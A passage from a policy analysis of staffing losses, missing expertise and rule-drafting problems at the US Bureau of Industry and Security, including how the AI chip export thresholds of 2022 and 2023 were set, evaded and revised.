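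The officials had a point about the budget, since a hiring plan made in 2024 would have gone wrong in March 2025, when the White House withheld $20 million. But the hours needed to process an application do not depend on the appropriation, and an estimate of them would be most useful in a year like 2026, when Congress granted less than half of the increase BIS had requested and managers had to decide which posts to fill first.

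Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to draw up a long-term workforce plan. GAO reports that in December 2025 the department said it would not respond further to any of the audit's four recommendations, which GAO still lists as open. Commerce may have a plan that it has not shared, but it has not published one to support its 2027 request.

In its 2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead argued for more staff by saying that its enforcement officers had an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, far more than at comparable agencies. These figures have the same weakness as applications per position, because nobody outside BIS knows how long a case takes or how many of the 26 are active. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", which would literally mean at least a hundredfold increase, but he was asking for an increase from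 299 positions to 669.

This evidence does not show that BIS has enough people. A caseload of 26 may well be too high, and licensing work clearly grew faster than the number of positions for it. But BIS cannot show how large the shortage is, or whether it should next hire an agent or an engineer. This is a management failure that more money will not necessarily correct.

### Departures since January 2025

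BIS was shrinking while Congress debated how much larger it should be. The fullest account is Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (April 10, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that TTNews also ran as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The investigation draws on federal personnel data and interviews with more than 20 anonymous sources.

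According to those data, BIS had 101 fewer employees than in 2024, a drop of 19 percent. That implies a fall from about 530 people, close to GAO's figure of 533, to about 430.

Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) found a net staff loss of 10.3 percent across the government in 2025 and 13.8 percent at the Commerce Department. Among the departments whose agencies review export licenses, State lost 19.1 percent of its staff, Energy lost 15.1 percent, and the Defense Department lost 8.4 percent of its own civilian staff, not counting the military services. These figures cover whole departments, and losses among the few people who review export licenses may have been larger or smaller.

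The 19 percent figure may overstate the loss of export control staff. One of Bloomberg's sources said about half of the roughly 85 people in the supply chain office had left or been pushed out. If nobody replaced them, that office accounts for about 42 of the 101 people lost. The rest of BIS would then have lost about 59 of its 447 people, or 13 percent, which is close to the average for Commerce. If the supply chain office hired replacements, the rest of BIS lost more than 13 percent.

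Export Administration seems to have fared worse than that average. Nearly a fifth of its staff had left, according to Bloomberg's review of LinkedIn profiles, the BIS website and interviews. Bloomberg based this share on 218 employees, but that is the number of funded positions, and only 204 were filled in September 2024. It also did not subtract new arrivals from departures. The figure therefore isn't strictly comparable with the federal data, though a loss of about 40 people is plausible. At least 15 of those who left were licensing officers, and an office that worked on export control policy with allies was empty.

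Turnover was heaviest among senior officials. Of the 12 most senior posts in Export Administration, ten had changed hands since the start of 2025, some more than once, and some officials were doing two jobs. Nine of the senior officials who left had been at BIS for at least ten years, under presidents of both parties. Their departures are more significant than the number of posts affected, which is not remarkable in itself because a new president normally replaces political appointees such as the assistant secretary.

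The departures had several causes. Matthew Borman, the most senior career official in Export Administration, and Eileen Albanese, who ran its national security office, left within weeks of President Trump's inauguration. A former colleague told CBS News that the new leadership had essentially fired them. Karen NiesVogel, who ran the office that drafts the regulations, left at about the same time but had long planned to retire, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses*.

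In January 2026, Liz Cannon resigned as head of the supply chain office. *Trump Administration Pushes Out Key Officials Focused on China Tech Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times, reported that senior officials had pressed her to leave and had put one of her deputies on leave. Business Standard's *Trump admin pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles* reported that Kevin Kurland had left in December 2025, after 28 years at BIS in several high-level posts.

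Most of the evidence on the 2025 losses points to political leaders as the cause. People who described the departures to reporters talked about dismissals, pressure and frustration, and none mentioned BIS being unable to meet its payroll. The president also ordered the hiring freeze of January 2025. Lack of money could have played some part, since BIS would have had to cut something if it never received the withheld emergency funds.

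The administration has not disputed the numbers. A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked. The White House described the agency's approach as "nimble and hands-on" and contrasted it with years of rubber-stamped licenses. When Cannon left, a BIS spokesperson said the staffing changes would strengthen the supply chain office.

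This reply would make sense if the people who left had been approving sales they should have refused, because a smaller but stricter staff might then protect more technology than a larger one. It is a weaker explanation for why the office for working with allies was empty, or why senior posts stayed open for so long.

Those vacancies lasted into late 2026. Noah Jaffe was performing the duties of assistant secretary for Export Administration in September 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS leadership and offices*. By April 2026, another temporary head, Steven Haines, was about to move elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and the White House had withdrawn its nominee for the permanent job. In November, CBS News found that a federal registry listed three senior BIS jobs as vacant: principal deputy in Export Administration, principal deputy in Export Enforcement, and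 chief of staff. The enforcement vacancy may be recent, because BIS still listed John Sonderman in that job in May.

### Recruitment and the July 2026 goal

BIS has been trying to hire. In February 2026 it advertised for engineers to work on national security controls, at salaries from $121,785 to $197,200 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *General Engineer Job in Washington, DC*, 2026). That month it also sought to fill NiesVogel's old job as head of the office that drafts its regulations (*Director Office of Exporter Services Job in Washington, DC*, 2026). In April it invited applications for its export control officer divisions (*CRIMINAL INVESTIGATOR Job in Washington, DC*, 2026). These notices are evidence that BIS wanted licensing and rule-writing staff as well as agents, but they don't show how many people it hired.

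The person familiar with BIS's operations told TTNews that BIS aimed to have 100 additional staff by July 2026. There is no public confirmation that it met this goal. Kessler's written statement for his July 14 testimony gave the number of enforcement positions but not how many were filled.

RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), summarizing reporting by The Atlantic, reported that BIS had fewer than 200 special agents in November. Commerce told The Atlantic that the number had risen but gave no figures. BIS listed about 150 criminal investigators in its 2026 budget request, so the net increase since then is probably below 50. If BIS had met its goal, at least half of the additional staff would have to be analysts, engineers or other employees who are not agents.

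The federal personnel office's data would be the obvious way to check. But *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information* (Heckman, 2026) reported on December 1 that the office has disabled public access to two workforce dashboards while it reviews the underlying data. The newest total available is last spring's figure of about 430 employees.

A net gain of 100 would only have returned BIS to about 530 people, its size in late 2024, but the number of funded positions had since grown to about 629. BIS had 430 employees in the spring, so nearly a third of those positions were empty, compared with 9 percent in September 2024. Some of these vacancies were unavoidable, because Congress had passed the 2026 budget only three months earlier. Still, BIS had roughly 200 vacancies when it asked for 448 more positions.

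Positions outside enforcement seem to have declined slightly between 2024 and 2026. Enforcement gained 52 positions while the agency's total rose by only about 44, which would leave the other units with about eight fewer combined.

### People on board and the work they can do

Whether the licensing workload at BIS appears to have fallen since 2023 can depend on whether it is measured per position or per employee. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in 2025. That is 140 for each of Export Administration's 218 positions, well below the 174 in 2023. But if a fifth of the positions were vacant, it is 175 per employee, and the workload had not fallen. Neither calculation accounts for the months when BIS leaders put applications on hold, which reduced the number processed but not the number waiting.

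Enforcement staff totals also include agents who may be doing other work. RedState reported that the Commerce Department assigned BIS agents, usually three or four at a time, to guard Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after members of his regular security detail quit. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and said Lutnick had faced credible threats. Four agents are about 2 percent of the force, too few to explain much of a backlog.

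Even when staff are in place, their work can stall while it waits for senior officials' approval. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler has insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every license, and a former employee told CBS News that "every possible decision" had to go through him. If so, extra licensing officers would mostly lengthen the queue for his approval. In CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, former officials made a similar complaint about investigations, but a spokesman for Lutnick called allegations of interference "completely false". The person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that leaders had taken more control of the agency's work, but denied that this had caused a backlog.

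The loss of experience is the hardest part to measure. The former officials who spoke to CBS News estimated that up to 50 skilled people had left in 18 months, but they used their own judgment of who was skilled. Pew Research Center found that the 2025 cuts across the government fell most heavily on young and recently hired workers, while the known departures from BIS are mostly of veterans. BIS may really differ, or reporters may be more likely to cover a director who leaves after 28 years than an analyst who leaves after one.

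The nine long-serving officials had at least 90 years of combined experience at BIS. Hiring nine recruits would restore the headcount but not that experience. Two former senior officials told Export Compliance Daily in early 2025 that BIS was already "one employee deep" in many areas of technology. In those areas, a single resignation leaves BIS with nobody who knows the subject, even though its headcount falls by only one.

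## Why knowledge of chips, supply chains and export law is scarce in government

BIS can come to depend on one employee for an area of technology because the work combines knowledge that people usually gain in separate careers. Engineers learn chip technology in laboratories and companies. Analysts learn who supplies whom from trade data, company records and foreign-language sources. Lawyers learn the regulations mostly by working with them for years.

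Most of the evidence on this shortage is testimony, and nearly every witness has a stake. Former officials may be loyal to old colleagues, and several now work for law firms that advise exporters. Companies want faster approvals, while critics in Congress mostly want stricter decisions. Anonymous sources can speak more freely, but readers can't judge how much they saw.

Accounts of the lack of expertise at BIS are most convincing where people who want different things agree. At a May 2023 hearing covered in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official who now advises exporters, asked Congress for more people and expertise. That December, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused BIS of being too lenient towards China, but they also found a lack of expertise and thought BIS had not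 prioritized hiring people with language, technical or geopolitical skills, according to WTTL's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*.

### Technology, supply chains and law

Technical knowledge means understanding what a chip or machine can do, including uses that its seller doesn't advertise. For example, a licensing officer has to know whether an etching tool, which removes material from a silicon wafer to form circuits, could make advanced chips even if it is sold for making older ones. William Reinsch, a former head of BIS, told Export Compliance Daily that in licensing "everything is in the weeds", and predicted many mistakes if the people who understood the items left.

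Knowledge of the supply chain covers who makes each part, who could replace that supplier, and which countries smugglers route goods through. Officials need it to judge whether a control would hurt its target or only shift the sale to a foreign competitor, and enforcement staff need it to recognize a suspicious buyer.

This knowledge is hard to build because the data are incomplete. In Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, the former BIS official Matthew Borman said the agency did not gain real expertise on what leaves the United States under its licenses until George W. Bush's second term. Exporters use only about half of the licenses they receive, so approvals are a poor guide to what foreign buyers have. BIS still lacks full data on goods leaving other countries, which it would need to follow chips from Malaysia to China, for example. Wolf told the 2023 hearing that many decisions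 rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data".

BIS has also had few Mandarin speakers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, cited the House committee's finding that BIS had one in-house Mandarin speaker, and added that the bureau later had two. Analysts who cannot read Chinese company records depend on translations and commercial databases.

Legal knowledge means knowing how definitions, exceptions and rules on foreign products interact. The lawyers Timura and Toussaint (2026) explained in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that US controls cover most items in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items that contain certain American inputs or are the direct product of certain American technology. A drafter who changes one definition can therefore affect a sale between two foreign companies.

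### A licensing question that needs all three

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to ship AI servers to a data center in Japan. The servers contain American-designed chips made in Taiwan. The data center belongs to a Singapore company with large Chinese investors, and it plans to rent out computing power over the internet. BIS has to decide whether the shipment needs a US license and, if so, whether to grant one.

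An engineer has to check whether the chips exceed the technical thresholds and whether the buyer could restore any features the manufacturer has switched off. A lawyer has to determine whether US rules apply to servers built in Taiwan and where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. If the headquarters are in China, the shipment needs a license even though the data center is in Japan, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*, which summarized BIS guidance from May 2026.

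The lawyer cannot apply that test until someone has traced who owns the Singapore company. That person should also find out whether the planned customers exist and, with the engineer's help, whether they need so much computing power. If some customers are Chinese, the lawyer must also consider the November 2026 rule on remote access.

Three specialists could answer the question together only if each knew enough to ask the others for the right facts. An engineer who has never heard of the ultimate-parent test, for example, has no reason to ask who owns a Japanese data center. People who can connect the three subjects are probably rarer than specialists in any one of them. Borman could connect them. His official BIS biography lists degrees in history and law, so he presumably learned about chips on the job.

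The need for so many skills may also come from a fault in the rules. Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer and former Navy intelligence officer, told the 2023 hearing that rules can't serve their purpose well if companies need "a technical person, an economist and a lawyer" to follow them. Chip companies struggled to interpret the October 2022 rules even though they employ the engineers who design the products. Simpler rules would require fewer experts to interpret them, but could create more licensing work. Timura and Toussaint expected BIS to write simpler rules "by choice or necessity" and warned exporters that such rules may cover far more transactions.

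### Pay, clearances and stock

An experienced chip designer would probably have to take a large pay cut to join BIS. The engineering jobs that BIS advertised in February 2026 paid up to $197,200, the ceiling of the general federal pay scale. Nvidia reported that its median employee received about $301,000, including stock, in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia pays unusually well and its figure covers every kind of job, while the federal figure leaves out a pension and better job security.

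Borman acknowledged that BIS has trouble hiring and keeping people, partly because industry pays more. He said the agency recruits by appealing to its mission and promising more responsibility at an earlier age. That seems to work for some people, since Borman and Eileen Albanese, who ran the office that licenses chip exports, each spent about 30 years in government.

Pay also explains the shortage of chip engineers better than it explains the shortage of Mandarin speakers. Ordinary federal salaries are enough to hire people who read Chinese, so the House committee's criticism of BIS's hiring priorities is more persuasive for language skills.

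Hiring is also slow. Federal agencies took an average of about 100 days to hire someone in fiscal 2023, and vetting for a top-secret clearance alone took about eight months on average in early 2025. BIS may be faster or slower than these averages, and a secret-level clearance usually takes less time. But GAO found that BIS keeps its background reports on foreign buyers on a secret-level system, so licensing staff need access to classified material. Clearances are generally open only to US citizens, which excludes many engineers in an industry that recruits worldwide.

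Chip companies pay many of their engineers partly in shares, which is another obstacle to hiring them into government. A federal conflict-of-interest law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own or their spouse's finances. The ethics rules have long allowed small holdings, generally up to $15,000 in a company directly involved in a case. An engineer from Nvidia could easily own more than that, and would have to either sell the shares or stay out of Nvidia's applications, where the engineer's knowledge would be most useful.

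The government can let new officials defer capital gains tax on shares they have to sell, so the immediate cost may be modest. They would still lose any future rise in the share price, and usually any shares the company had promised but not yet delivered.

### Training and unwritten knowledge

New recruits can't do the whole job right away. Reid Whitten, a trade lawyer, told Export Compliance Daily that even experts in their field need time to get up to speed unless they have done "hands-on work of tinkering with these regulations". He did not say how long, and the time needed presumably varies a lot between checking a routine application and drafting a chip rule.

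Recruits also have to learn how BIS decided earlier cases. Defense officials told GAO that they search old licenses for precedents when they review new applications. An old license shows what BIS approved and on what conditions. It may not show which alternatives officials rejected or what worried them about the buyer, though an experienced colleague may remember.

Written guidance doesn't always make up for missing knowledge. A 2014 BIS memorandum on license conditions was still causing disputes a decade later. Defense officials called it outdated and confusing, and told GAO it was unclear whether the reviewing agencies had ever agreed to its instructions. Even without hiring chip designers, BIS could rely less on staff memory by recording the reasons for its decisions and updating such guidance.

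Some of the shortages stem more from a lack of trained backup staff than from a lack of rare talent. According to the House committee, BIS at one point had only one employee who could operate and maintain its system for publishing rules in the Federal Register, though other staff could have learned to do it.

Experienced officials are also valuable to companies. Borman and Albanese both joined Akin, a law firm where Wolf already worked. Business Standard reported that Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, went to the machinery maker Caterpillar. *Commerce Department Senior Counsel Joins MoFo In DC* (Rodgers, 2026) reported that in May 2026 a senior lawyer from the Commerce office that advises BIS moved to another law firm, Morrison Foerster. Law360's *Ex-DOJ, Commerce Dept. Leaders Open Export Controls Shop* reported that two former federal prosecutors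 who had worked on export controls at the Justice and Commerce Departments started their own firm.

The moves give exporters access to knowledge that BIS has lost, so a new licensing officer may face an applicant whose lawyer helped write the rule. But the moves don't prove that these people left because of low pay, since the administration reportedly removed the two most senior of them.

### The loss of Borman, Albanese and others

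Anonymous sources also told Reuters that the administration had forced out Borman and Albanese (*Trump administration pushes out top China export policy official, sources say*).

Borman had helped carry out chip controls under presidents of both parties and had helped bring more than 30 countries into the controls on Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Reinsch told Export Compliance Daily that Borman led the writing of the American rules against Russia and "holds the place together". Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said in The Korea Times (2025) that nobody could replace such expertise.

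People tend to be generous about a respected colleague who has just lost his job, so the facts about Borman's work are better evidence than words like "indispensable." He oversaw the drafting of rules, knew their exceptions and dealt with allied governments. He once joked to The New York Times that BIS spent 100 percent of its time on Russia, another 100 percent on China and another 100 percent on everything else. He had been in the department for more than 30 years and would have retired before long, so BIS would have needed a successor even without his dismissal.

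Akin credits Albanese on its website with a "key role" in developing the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, CBS News reported. A law firm has reason to praise its own staff, but the description fits her job. The head of a licensing office sees which applications a rule produces and where its wording causes problems, and BIS can use that knowledge when it revises the rule.

TTNews reported that the director responsible for semiconductor licensing had also left, but did not name the director, who could be Albanese or a manager under her. A former employee told CBS News that BIS had lost "our key expert on chips", who could be either of them or someone else. BIS may therefore have lost anywhere from one to three leading chip specialists.

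Meghan Harris, who worked at BIS and the National Security Council in Trump's first term, predicted in early 2025 that losing Borman and other experts on the regulations would slow BIS down. She said the administration wanted an AI chip rule that was "stronger but simpler", which would be hard to write without them. BIS did not formally end the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026. The delay fits her prediction, but disagreement among the agencies could also explain it.

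The empty International Policy Office had dealt with allies and worked on policy towards particular countries, including the controls on Russia. Officials learn much of what an ally's law and politics permit by dealing repeatedly with their foreign counterparts, so a new team would have to rebuild those contacts.

BIS's leaders seem to have left the office empty more by choice than for lack of candidates. In *Management Matters*, a 2026 CSIS column, Reinsch wrote that BIS's leaders had limited staff travel and that the administration had announced it would stop attending meetings of the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries coordinate export controls. Timura and Toussaint wrote more cautiously that BIS had reduced its coordination with allies but not ended it.

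The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported that it had worked with the US Trade Representative to add export control commitments to several trade agreements. Trade negotiators may get a partner to promise to align its controls, but someone still has to compare the two countries' control lists, tool by tool. In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren asked BIS whether it still sent staff to Wassenaar and similar groups and, if not, whether the reason was staffing or policy.

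Even when an agency has experts, its leaders may not consult them. A former official told CBS News that staff learned from The New York Times that Nvidia could sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. Bloomberg's sources said career staff had warned Kessler that the 2025 rule on companies owned by listed firms would be difficult to implement, though a person familiar with the bureau's operations denied this. If the sources are right, BIS had people who understood the problem, and a larger staff would not have changed the decision.

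### Advice from outside BIS

BIS has long used technical advisory committees to fill gaps in its knowledge. According to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*, the committees' industry members come from companies that make controlled goods or goods that BIS may control. These members serve without pay for up to four consecutive years and must keep the committees' deliberations secret.

These committees became less open to the public in 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025) reported that the public parts of five consecutive meetings each lasted less than a minute, when they had lasted hours as recently as June. The change followed a June meeting at which a BIS employee revealed that the agency was working on a rule about subsidiaries of listed companies, so leaders may have wanted to prevent leaks of plans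 that could move markets.

Witnesses disagree about how much BIS lost. Borman said the open sessions gave staff the views of companies without a seat on a committee. A former official remembered useful suggestions from two freight forwarders, who arrange shipments for exporters. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had spoken at the sessions, questioned their value because senior leaders rarely came and she never heard back about her own suggestions.

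Reinsch wrote in 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had let its technical advisory committees "lie dormant", which is a little too strong. BIS scheduled a meeting of its emerging technology committee for June 2, 2026, with 15 minutes in public and up to six and a half hours in private. But by November, BIS listed only that committee and one on deregulation, and neither had a meeting scheduled. A 2026 House bill would require committees on eight topics, one of them covering chips and AI, according to Congress Docket's *Export control technical advisory committees*.

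The Energy Department's national laboratories are another source of advice. Their scientists help the department assess nuclear exports, and some of the labs run supercomputers built from the same kinds of chips that BIS controls. The scientists can work out, without asking the seller, what a large cluster of chips could do.

The Defense Department has its own engineers for reviewing exports, and they are better placed than BIS to judge military uses. But they usually have only 30 days to review an application. Stephen Coonen, who used to work on export controls at the Pentagon, proposed allowing 90 days, 180 days or even a year for some applications involving China. He argued in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Completely Failing to Stop Sensitive Tech Exports to China* (2023) that this would allow more meaningful technical analysis and more intelligence research. Exporters would have to wait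 longer, including those whose applications turned out to be harmless.

Think tanks can study a supply chain for months, and some employ people who know BIS well. Borman advises CSIS, and Kate Koren became deputy head of its economics program after leaving BIS in January 2026. But outside researchers generally cannot see license applications or classified intelligence. When the research nonprofit Epoch estimated how many AI chips smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, its highest figure was more than five times its lowest.

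### Relying on companies for technical facts

None of these sources can fully replace the companies themselves. Reinsch argued that only people working in advanced research and manufacturing really know the latest technology. He wrote that BIS has competent experts, but that they are not on site and have to get their information from company employees.

Relying on companies for technical knowledge gives them influence over the rules they must follow. Suppose BIS asks a toolmaker which measurement separates equipment for older chips from equipment for advanced ones. The company could answer truthfully but recommend a measurement that leaves its best-selling machine uncontrolled. It could also exaggerate how easily a foreign rival could take its sales. An official without independent knowledge might not notice either.

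A former official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Biden, Trump Officials Say More Actions Expected* (2024) said agencies should listen to what industry says but "not always accept it as true". They can check a company's answers with its competitors, whose interests often differ, or with Defense Department engineers and the national laboratories. To do this well, BIS needs its own engineers who can recognize which answers conflict and why.

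Kessler's solution was to tell employees in March 2025 to limit their conversations with companies, according to Export Compliance Daily. This should reduce lobbying of the staff, but it also deprives them of technical news and reports of suspicious orders. The restriction was not total, since BIS stated in its annual report that licensing officers worked directly with companies during fiscal 2025.

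Companies kept their access to the top of BIS. Bloomberg's sources said Kessler tells companies to call him if they want a license approved, and Reinsch wrote that a personal meeting with him had become the only reliable way to get action. If so, companies now make their case to Kessler, a trade lawyer, instead of to the engineers who could test their technical claims. Timura and Toussaint told exporters that new policymakers and the "loss of institutional memory" could create an opening to argue for different controls. Their advice on how to benefit from the turnover is useful evidence that it weakened BIS's position.

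### The case that some departures helped

Critics of the old BIS think its experts knew enough but drew the wrong conclusions. Nazak Nikakhtar, who led BIS for a time during Trump's first term, told the 2023 hearing that its licensing officials were "pro-business" and needed a complete change of culture. Coonen said BIS approved applications unless it had specific evidence that the buyer would divert the goods, which was extremely difficult to get. On this view, replacing staff who were used to approving exports could improve security even if BIS lost some technical skill.

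The House committee made similar charges in its 61-page report. The committee found that BIS approved exports to China too readily and put companies' business interests first, according to AJOT's *Key Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs*. But the report drew extensively on Coonen's work, so it doesn't independently confirm Coonen's charges.

According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, mostly for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, while BIS granted only 16 between April and December 2025. The monthly average fell from about 44 over Biden's four years to fewer than two.

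A drop this large shows that BIS became much stricter towards listed companies, but it does not show that the staff who left had been the obstacle. Political leaders and the reviewing agencies set the policy for these cases, and Nikakhtar complained at the hearing that too many listed companies qualified for case-by-case review. A new under secretary could have ordered the same licensing officers to refuse applications. The leaders who ended what they called rubber-stamping also allowed case-by-case review of H200 sales to China, which suggests that approvals depend heavily on who is in charge.

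An earlier review by the Commerce Department's inspector general found that the licensing staff's actions during the approval process were adequate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. But it also found that BIS had not minimized the risk of unauthorized releases of controlled technology and software to China.

Nobody has published records showing that Borman or Albanese, who have both left, approved exports against the evidence. Such records would strengthen the critics' case. Both officials had worked on the controls that first cut China off from the most advanced AI chips.

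## How the main AI chip rules were written, corrected and withdrawn

BIS's rules were not clearly better before Borman and Albanese left than after, despite how much their colleagues said the two mattered. BIS left a large loophole in its first AI chip rule while both of them worked there. A year after they left, it turned a presidential announcement into a detailed chip rule in 36 days.

Examining the rules one at a time helps to separate the causes. The relevant facts for each are when officials could have known about the problem, when they acted, who drafted the rule and what officials had to fix afterwards.

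### The October 2022 thresholds

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a license for China only if it reached both of two limits. One was a computing power score of 4,800 (speed times bit length, like the total processing performance in the H200 policy). The other was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Chips made for training large AI models typically have fast links because companies train these models on thousands of chips working together.

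Nvidia's A100, then the standard training chip, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which exceeded the computing limit by 4 percent. Its link runs at 600 gigabytes per second, which was exactly the link limit.

Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which has the same speed and the same score of 4,992 but a link of only 400 gigabytes per second. It needed no license. Nvidia later did the same with the faster H100, whose export version was the H800.

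| Chip | Speed (trillions of 16-bit operations per second) | Score | Link (gigabytes per second) | Reached both 2022 limits | Reached a 2023 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The slower link was a handicap, but engineers could work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

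When a rule covers only chips that exceed two limits at once, a designer can avoid it by getting under whichever limit is easier. Nvidia could also start early, because in late August 2022, six weeks before the rule, the government told the company in a letter that it would need licenses for chips that matched the A100 in both computing power and link speed.

The link limit kept Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, out of the 2022 controls. The card scores about 5,285, which is more than the A100, but its connection to other chips is far slower. When BIS dropped the link limit a year later, the card came under the controls. The drafters had to either leave room for a modified training chip or restrict a gaming product, and in 2022 they left room for the chip, knowingly or not.

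News of the A800 came out in early November 2022, a month after the rule. BIS released its fix on October 17, 2023, and the new chip limits took effect on November 17, so Chinese companies had about a year to buy the modified chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* described the new rules as closing loopholes and mentioned press reports that BIS would update them at least annually.

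A staff shortage may have contributed to the delay, because the same specialists were also writing the controls on Russia. But the most experienced of them were still at BIS, and the main fix only dropped one condition. BIS also chose to release the chip fix together with new rules on chipmaking equipment, though it could have issued the fix alone. The equipment rules depended on Japan and the Netherlands, whose own equipment controls took effect in July and September 2023. The best explanation for the original defect is that BIS lacked information about how cheaply Nvidia could change its product and how little its customers would lose.

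The 2023 test had a milder form of the same weakness. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license, whatever its link speed. BIS also set lower limits based on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a density between 1.6 and 3.2 was controlled if it scored at least 2,400, and a denser chip if it scored at least 1,600. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a density of about 2.9 and a score of 2,368, so the controls missed it by 1.3 percent of the 2,400 limit.

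The H20 is slow at training but has fast memory, which helps with running finished models. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 test measured memory speed. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 through another letter to Nvidia, and BIS included a memory limit in its H200 policy of January 2026. With more chip engineers, BIS might have predicted the H20, but Nvidia would still have known its own options better.

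BIS also made mistakes in the 2023 rules. In April 2024, more than five months after publishing them, it issued another rule that "corrects inadvertent errors", according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), which quotes the notice. BIS's *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules* described the same document as revising and clarifying the two earlier rules. BIS's admission of error is better evidence of strained drafting than a count of amendments, which would include policy changes, but it doesn't show whether the cause was too few drafters, too little time or ordinary human error.

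### The December 2024 chip and equipment rule

By 2024, BIS had restricted AI processors but not the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them, which Chinese companies needed for their own processors. Chinese companies could also still buy some chipmaking tools from factories outside the United States. The memory gap was publicly known by August 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's memory chips because they expected US controls.

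BIS issued its rule on December 2. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to the control list, revised eight others and extended its authority over foreign-made products. The text takes up 41 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules.

The four months between the news report and the rule gave Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Diplomacy explains at least part of the wait, because BIS was claiming authority over tools made in allied countries. The final rule exempted several of those countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, that could impose their own controls. More drafters would not have got those governments to agree sooner, though more negotiators might have.

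The effect of a small staff is easier to see in the last weeks of the Biden administration, which ended on January 20, 2025. Between December 2, 2024, and January 16, 2025, BIS released this rule, the AI Diffusion Rule and a rule on how chip factories should vet their customers. The factory rule came six weeks after the December rule, and its title includes "Amendments and Clarifications" and an extension of a comment period.

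Producing three major rules in under seven weeks would strain any small group of specialists, and more specialists would probably have made fewer mistakes. But the deadline was political, and BIS might also have made fewer mistakes with the same staff and another six months.

The factory rule also created a new approval for chip designers, who had until April 13, 2026, to apply. BIS extended the deadline to December 31, effective April 7, six days before the original deadline, according to PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* (2026). The extension would have helped both an agency short of reviewers and companies short of time, so it is weak evidence that either shortage prompted it.

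### The AI Diffusion Rule and its missing replacement

BIS already required licenses to send advanced chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers could buy them elsewhere, and Chinese companies could use data centers abroad. With the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration tried to address these problems through worldwide controls. BIS's press release of January 13, 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, described controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed AI models. Weights are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and the owner of a closed model keeps them private. The rule sorted countries into three tiers with different access to chips, as the National Law Review explained. Companies were to start complying on May 15.

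BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip companies and allied governments had protested against it. The withdrawal was a political choice by a new administration, and better drafting would not have prevented it.

The failure to replace the rule is harder to explain. BIS said a new regime would follow, but by April 2026 the Commerce Department had withdrawn its latest attempt at one, TTNews reported. BIS lost much of its senior rule-writing staff during the same months, so the replacement is the major rule that a staff shortage most plausibly slowed.

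Some evidence also suggests that BIS's leaders preferred to manage without a general rule. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, praised Kessler for replacing caps on each country's chips with confidential license terms, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and the United Arab Emirates signed their framework in May 2025. In July 2026, BIS announced that the Emirati government and certain companies could receive advanced chips without a license. An administration that deals with countries one by one has less need for a worldwide rule, but it still needs staff to negotiate and check each agreement.

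The rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after BIS abandoned it. Morrison Foerster noted that parts of it had restated older BIS guidance, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied. Removing the rule in November 2026 took some legal skill because BIS kept one license exception for manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made chips. A fully staffed regulations office could have done this in 2025, but only if its leaders had decided what to keep.

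### The affiliates rule
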